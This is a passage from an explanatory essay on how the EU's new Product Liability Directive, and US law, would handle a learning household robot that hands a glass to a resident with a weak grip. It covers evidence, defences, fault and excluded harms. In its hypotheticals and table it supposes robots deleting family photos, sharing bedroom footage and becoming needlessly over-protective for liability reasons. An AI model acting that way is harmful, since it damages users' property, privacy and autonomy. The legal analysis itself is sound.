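That reply is weaker if the maker sold the robot to people with limited strength or reach, because courts must consider the specific needs of the intended users. A weak grip is normal among those users, so a robot that puts a glass into a weak hand without checking is arguably less safe than they are entitled to expect. The resident's case is harder if the maker advertised the robot for any household.

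Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Under Recital 32, a maker that builds a product that can start to behave in unexpected ways should still be liable when this behaviour does harm. But a recital can't replace the article it explains, so the resident probably still has to show that the robot was less safe than people may expect, not just that it did something unexpected and harmful.

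A line in the manual about unsuitable objects wouldn't protect the manufacturer, because under recital 31 manufacturers can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect of a product. If a later update makes the robot ask before bringing glass, that doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

Learning also complicates the rule that a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Two robots that were identical when they left the factory may behave differently after six months in different kitchens. The resident could argue that the defect lies in the learning software both robots share, but courts have yet to decide whether that is enough.

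### Proving what went wrong

The resident doesn't know why the robot chose the glass, but the maker may have the log, the list of features and the test results. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can get relevant evidence from the maker. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and they can protect trade secrets. They can also make the maker present the evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents. The maker can request evidence too, such as medical records about the resident's grip.

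Suppose the documents show that the robot had no feature for grip strength and that its designers assumed the resident could always manage either vessel. The resident may have used the glass only on days when their arm was stronger. This would be good evidence that the robot misinterpreted the resident's choices.

Article 10 also lets courts presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose evidence, if the robot doesn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if there is an obvious malfunction. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The lifting robot in Porter's example, which wrenched Tom's shoulders, would probably count as obviously malfunctioning. The kitchen robot probably wouldn't, because it smoothly did what it had learned to do. Many mistakes about preferences will look like this, which makes them harder to prove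 than mechanical failures.

Sometimes technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The court then presumes a defect, or its link to the injury, if the resident shows that the defect or link is likely. Under Recital 48, machine learning can be a source of such complexity, and claimants need not explain how an AI system works. The maker can rebut the presumption.

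This would help if the parties disagreed about whether the robot had let go of the glass too early. It helps less when everyone agrees about what happened, because the question is then whether people are entitled to expect a robot not to bring glass to someone with a weak hand, and technical evidence alone can't settle that.

Countries may also apply the presumption differently. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals used wording that is less demanding than "excessive difficulties" and might conflict with the Directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules. The European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission to clarify these presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*.

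### A defect nobody could have discovered

The maker of a learning robot might try to use the *development risk defence*. Under Article 11(1)(e), a maker isn't liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Izquierdo Grau, in *Development risks defence in the digital age*, calls this defence one of the pillars of product liability law.

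Proving this is much harder than proving that the designers did not foresee an action. Under recital 52, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company actually knew, so the defence does not help designers who never thought about weak hands. The maker also can't argue that it was unable to predict which resident would drop which glass, because the defence concerns the defect, not the particular accident.

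A robot may be defective because it mistakes what a person is able to do for what they want. Jonnavittula and Losey described this problem in 2020 and tested a remedy on a real robot arm. A few trials with people who have a weak grip would probably also have revealed it. The defence that the defect could not have been discovered therefore looks hopeless in this case.

The defence might also expire while the robot is in use. Article 11 refers to knowledge at the time of sale or while the product was within the manufacturer's control, but recital 52 mentions only the period of control. If courts follow the recital, a maker that can still update its robots will lose the defence once researchers publish a way to find the defect.

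Tom's accident would be a better case for the defence. An unusual way of speaking and the noise of a lawnmower together made the robot pull too hard, and perhaps no known test would have revealed this. His compensation could then depend on where he lives. Under Article 18, a member state may keep existing rules that make producers liable even for undiscoverable defects, if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. It may also introduce new rules of this kind, but only for specific categories of products, and only if the rules serve the public interest and are proportionate to their purpose. It must first wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion.

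Reed Smith reports that Finland has long excluded the defence and is continuing to do so, while Germany is keeping it except for genetic engineering products. Hungary restricts it for medicines that people use as instructed. If Tom's robot had an undiscoverable defect, he could win in Finland and lose in Germany.

### Learning after the sale

The maker might argue instead that the robot was safe when it left the factory and became unsafe in the resident's kitchen. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they supplied the product. But under Article 11(2), this defence is not available if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, directly or through another company. Recital 50 specifically includes machine-learning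 algorithms, so the maker is unlikely to defeat the claim by arguing that the robot learned the behaviour from the resident.

Liability is less clear once the maker can no longer update the robot. A robot that keeps learning offline might develop a defect outside the maker's control. The resident could reply that the learning method was defective from the start because it could always have produced this result. The Directive doesn't require makers to provide updates, but a maker that could have supplied one and didn't may be liable for the consequences.

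If another company made the preference-learning software and that software was defective, the resident can claim the full amount from either company. If the robot's maker is outside the EU, the importer is liable too. But the Directive doesn't cover services as such. Companies steer some robots remotely, and if an operator chose the glass, a court might treat that choice as a faulty service rather than a defect in the robot. The resident would then have to rely on contract law or prove negligence.

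### The resident's own fault

Under Article 13, the maker has to pay in full even if a third party helped cause the injury, for example a neighbour who moved the glass to where the robot could reach it. But the court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. If it valued the damage at €8,000 and reduced the award by a quarter for the resident's fault, the maker would pay €6,000.

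The maker would have a poor case if it argued that the resident knew about their weak grip and took the glass anyway, because it sells robots to people with weak hands. An impairment isn't a fault, and under recital 31, foreseeable use includes the foreseeable mistakes of someone who isn't concentrating. The maker's case would be stronger if the resident had carelessly failed to install an update that would have prevented the accident.

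Article 15 prevents makers from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to the injured person, so a clause in which the resident accepts responsibility for whatever the robot learns from them would not block the claim. National law can't cap the amount of that liability either.

### Harm the Directive leaves out

If the resident wins, the maker pays for the glass and for losses that follow from the cut, such as medical costs and lost income. The old rules excluded the first €500 of property damage, but Januschewsky notes that this threshold has disappeared. Compensation for pain depends on national law, as would compensation for a keepsake's sentimental value.

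Article 6 covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. A robot that misreads someone's preferences may cause losses that Article 6 doesn't cover.

| What the robot does | What the resident loses | Whether Article 6 covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Brings a glass to a weak hand | Health and a glass | Yes |
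| Pours away dissolved medicine | The medicine, and health if the missed dose causes illness | Yes |
| Deletes family photographs to free storage | Private data | Yes, if recovering or replacing them costs money |
| Moves everything to different cupboards | Time, and the ability to find things | No |
| Does chores the resident wanted to keep doing | Independence | No, unless it leads to a recognised injury or illness |
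| Shares footage of the bedroom | Privacy | No, though data protection law may apply |

When Article 6 covers the loss, the resident still has to prove a defect. For losses it doesn't cover, they may have a claim under contract law or other national rules, which the Directive leaves in place. But someone who gradually stops choosing their own cup because the robot always brings one may find no law that treats this as damage.

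### Safety rules for robots that change

Safety regulations affect compensation because a product that breaks them can be presumed defective. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to apply from 20 January 2027, has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must not let them act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. When assessing risks, the maker must also consider how the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve. The Regulation excludes many household appliances that other electrical safety laws cover, so it may not apply to every home robot.

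These rules would do little about the glass, because bringing drinks is part of the robot's defined task and its arm stayed where it was supposed to be. They restrict what the robot may do more than they regulate how well it understands the person it serves.

The AI Act sets further duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which may include AI that performs safety functions in some robots. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until the duties apply, a claimant can't use a breach of them to establish a presumption.

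### The dispute over an AI liability law

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have helped people who had to prove somebody's fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had caused the system's output. Someone injured by a robot in a care home might have used the directive against the home, which did not make the robot. It would not have created a new right to compensation for lost independence.

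On 22 October 2026, the centrist parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over AI liability in the European Parliament (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called it a big mistake to withdraw the liability law and asked for it back. The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak, who wants a liability act that also covers testing and development, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

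Van Sparrentak's comparison is less useful for home robots, because the new Directive already treats these robots much like phone chargers. Kokalari's reply omits that the AI Act mainly regulates how companies develop and use AI and doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation.

In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, traces the debate to recent incidents in which companies' experiments with AI caused or could have caused harm. Household robots have had little to do with it. Uuk counts Axel Voss, a centre-right MEP, among those who see gaps in the law, so the disagreement doesn't follow party lines exactly.

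### The same accident in the United States

American product liability law differs between states, but many courts draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under its test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The resident would probably have to propose a safer design, such as a robot that brings unbreakable cups unless somebody asks for glass. Some states also use a test based on what ordinary consumers expect, which is closer to Article 7.

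Under the *Restatement* test, the resident has to show that the risk was foreseeable, whereas under the EU Directive the maker has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. Both tests probably favour the resident in the case of the glass, but who has to prove what could matter a great deal in a case like Tom's.

The resident could also sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a setting for people with a weak grip adds $5 to the cost of each robot and removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10,000 injury. The setting would prevent an average of $10 of harm per robot, so leaving it out would be careless.

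In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a home robot's software. Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far* reports that lawmakers proposed further AI safeguards over the summer and early autumn of 2026.

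### Whether liability keeps useful robots away

The case for strict liability is largely that companies can bear and reduce the risk better than users can. Suppose a company has 10,000 robots in use, and 20 people a year suffer injuries costing €8,000 each. Spread over all the robots, that is €16 per robot a year, whereas one resident might struggle to pay €8,000. The company can also change the design, and it knows far more about the robot than its users do. Under a fault-based rule, the resident would have to find out what the designers knew and show that a careful company would have acted differently. Recital 2 calls liability without fault the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly.

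The opposing argument is that makers will pass the cost of liability on to customers, or avoid the customers most likely to get hurt. Disabled people could lose the most. Courts consider the needs of a product's intended users, so a company that designs a robot for people with weak hands must meet a higher standard than one that sells a general household robot. The company might leave that market, and some people would then have neither a robot nor a person to pick up things they drop.

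Liability could also make robots too protective. Suppose one glass in 50,000 leads to a claim of €8,000. Each glass then costs the maker 16 cents on average, or about €58 a year for a resident who has one every day. Refusing to bring a glass costs the maker nothing under the Directive, however much the resident dislikes plastic. The cheapest policy is to bring plastic to everybody, including residents who understand the risk and would accept it. Even if they signed a waiver, it would have no effect.

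This seems a more serious problem than the €16, but it isn't a good reason to make residents pay for injuries caused by defective robots. A maker can let the resident choose glass explicitly, explain the risk and offer a glass that is easier to hold. A robot that carries out an informed request is less likely to fall short of the level of safety that people may expect, though the maker can't be certain that a court will agree.

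Under Article 8 of the Directive, member states may also set up compensation schemes, preferably not funded with public money, for people who can't recover damages because nobody is liable or the company is insolvent. Evidence about deterrence will take time to gather. The Commission has until 9 December 2030 to report on the Directive's costs and benefits, and on whether companies can get insurance against claims.
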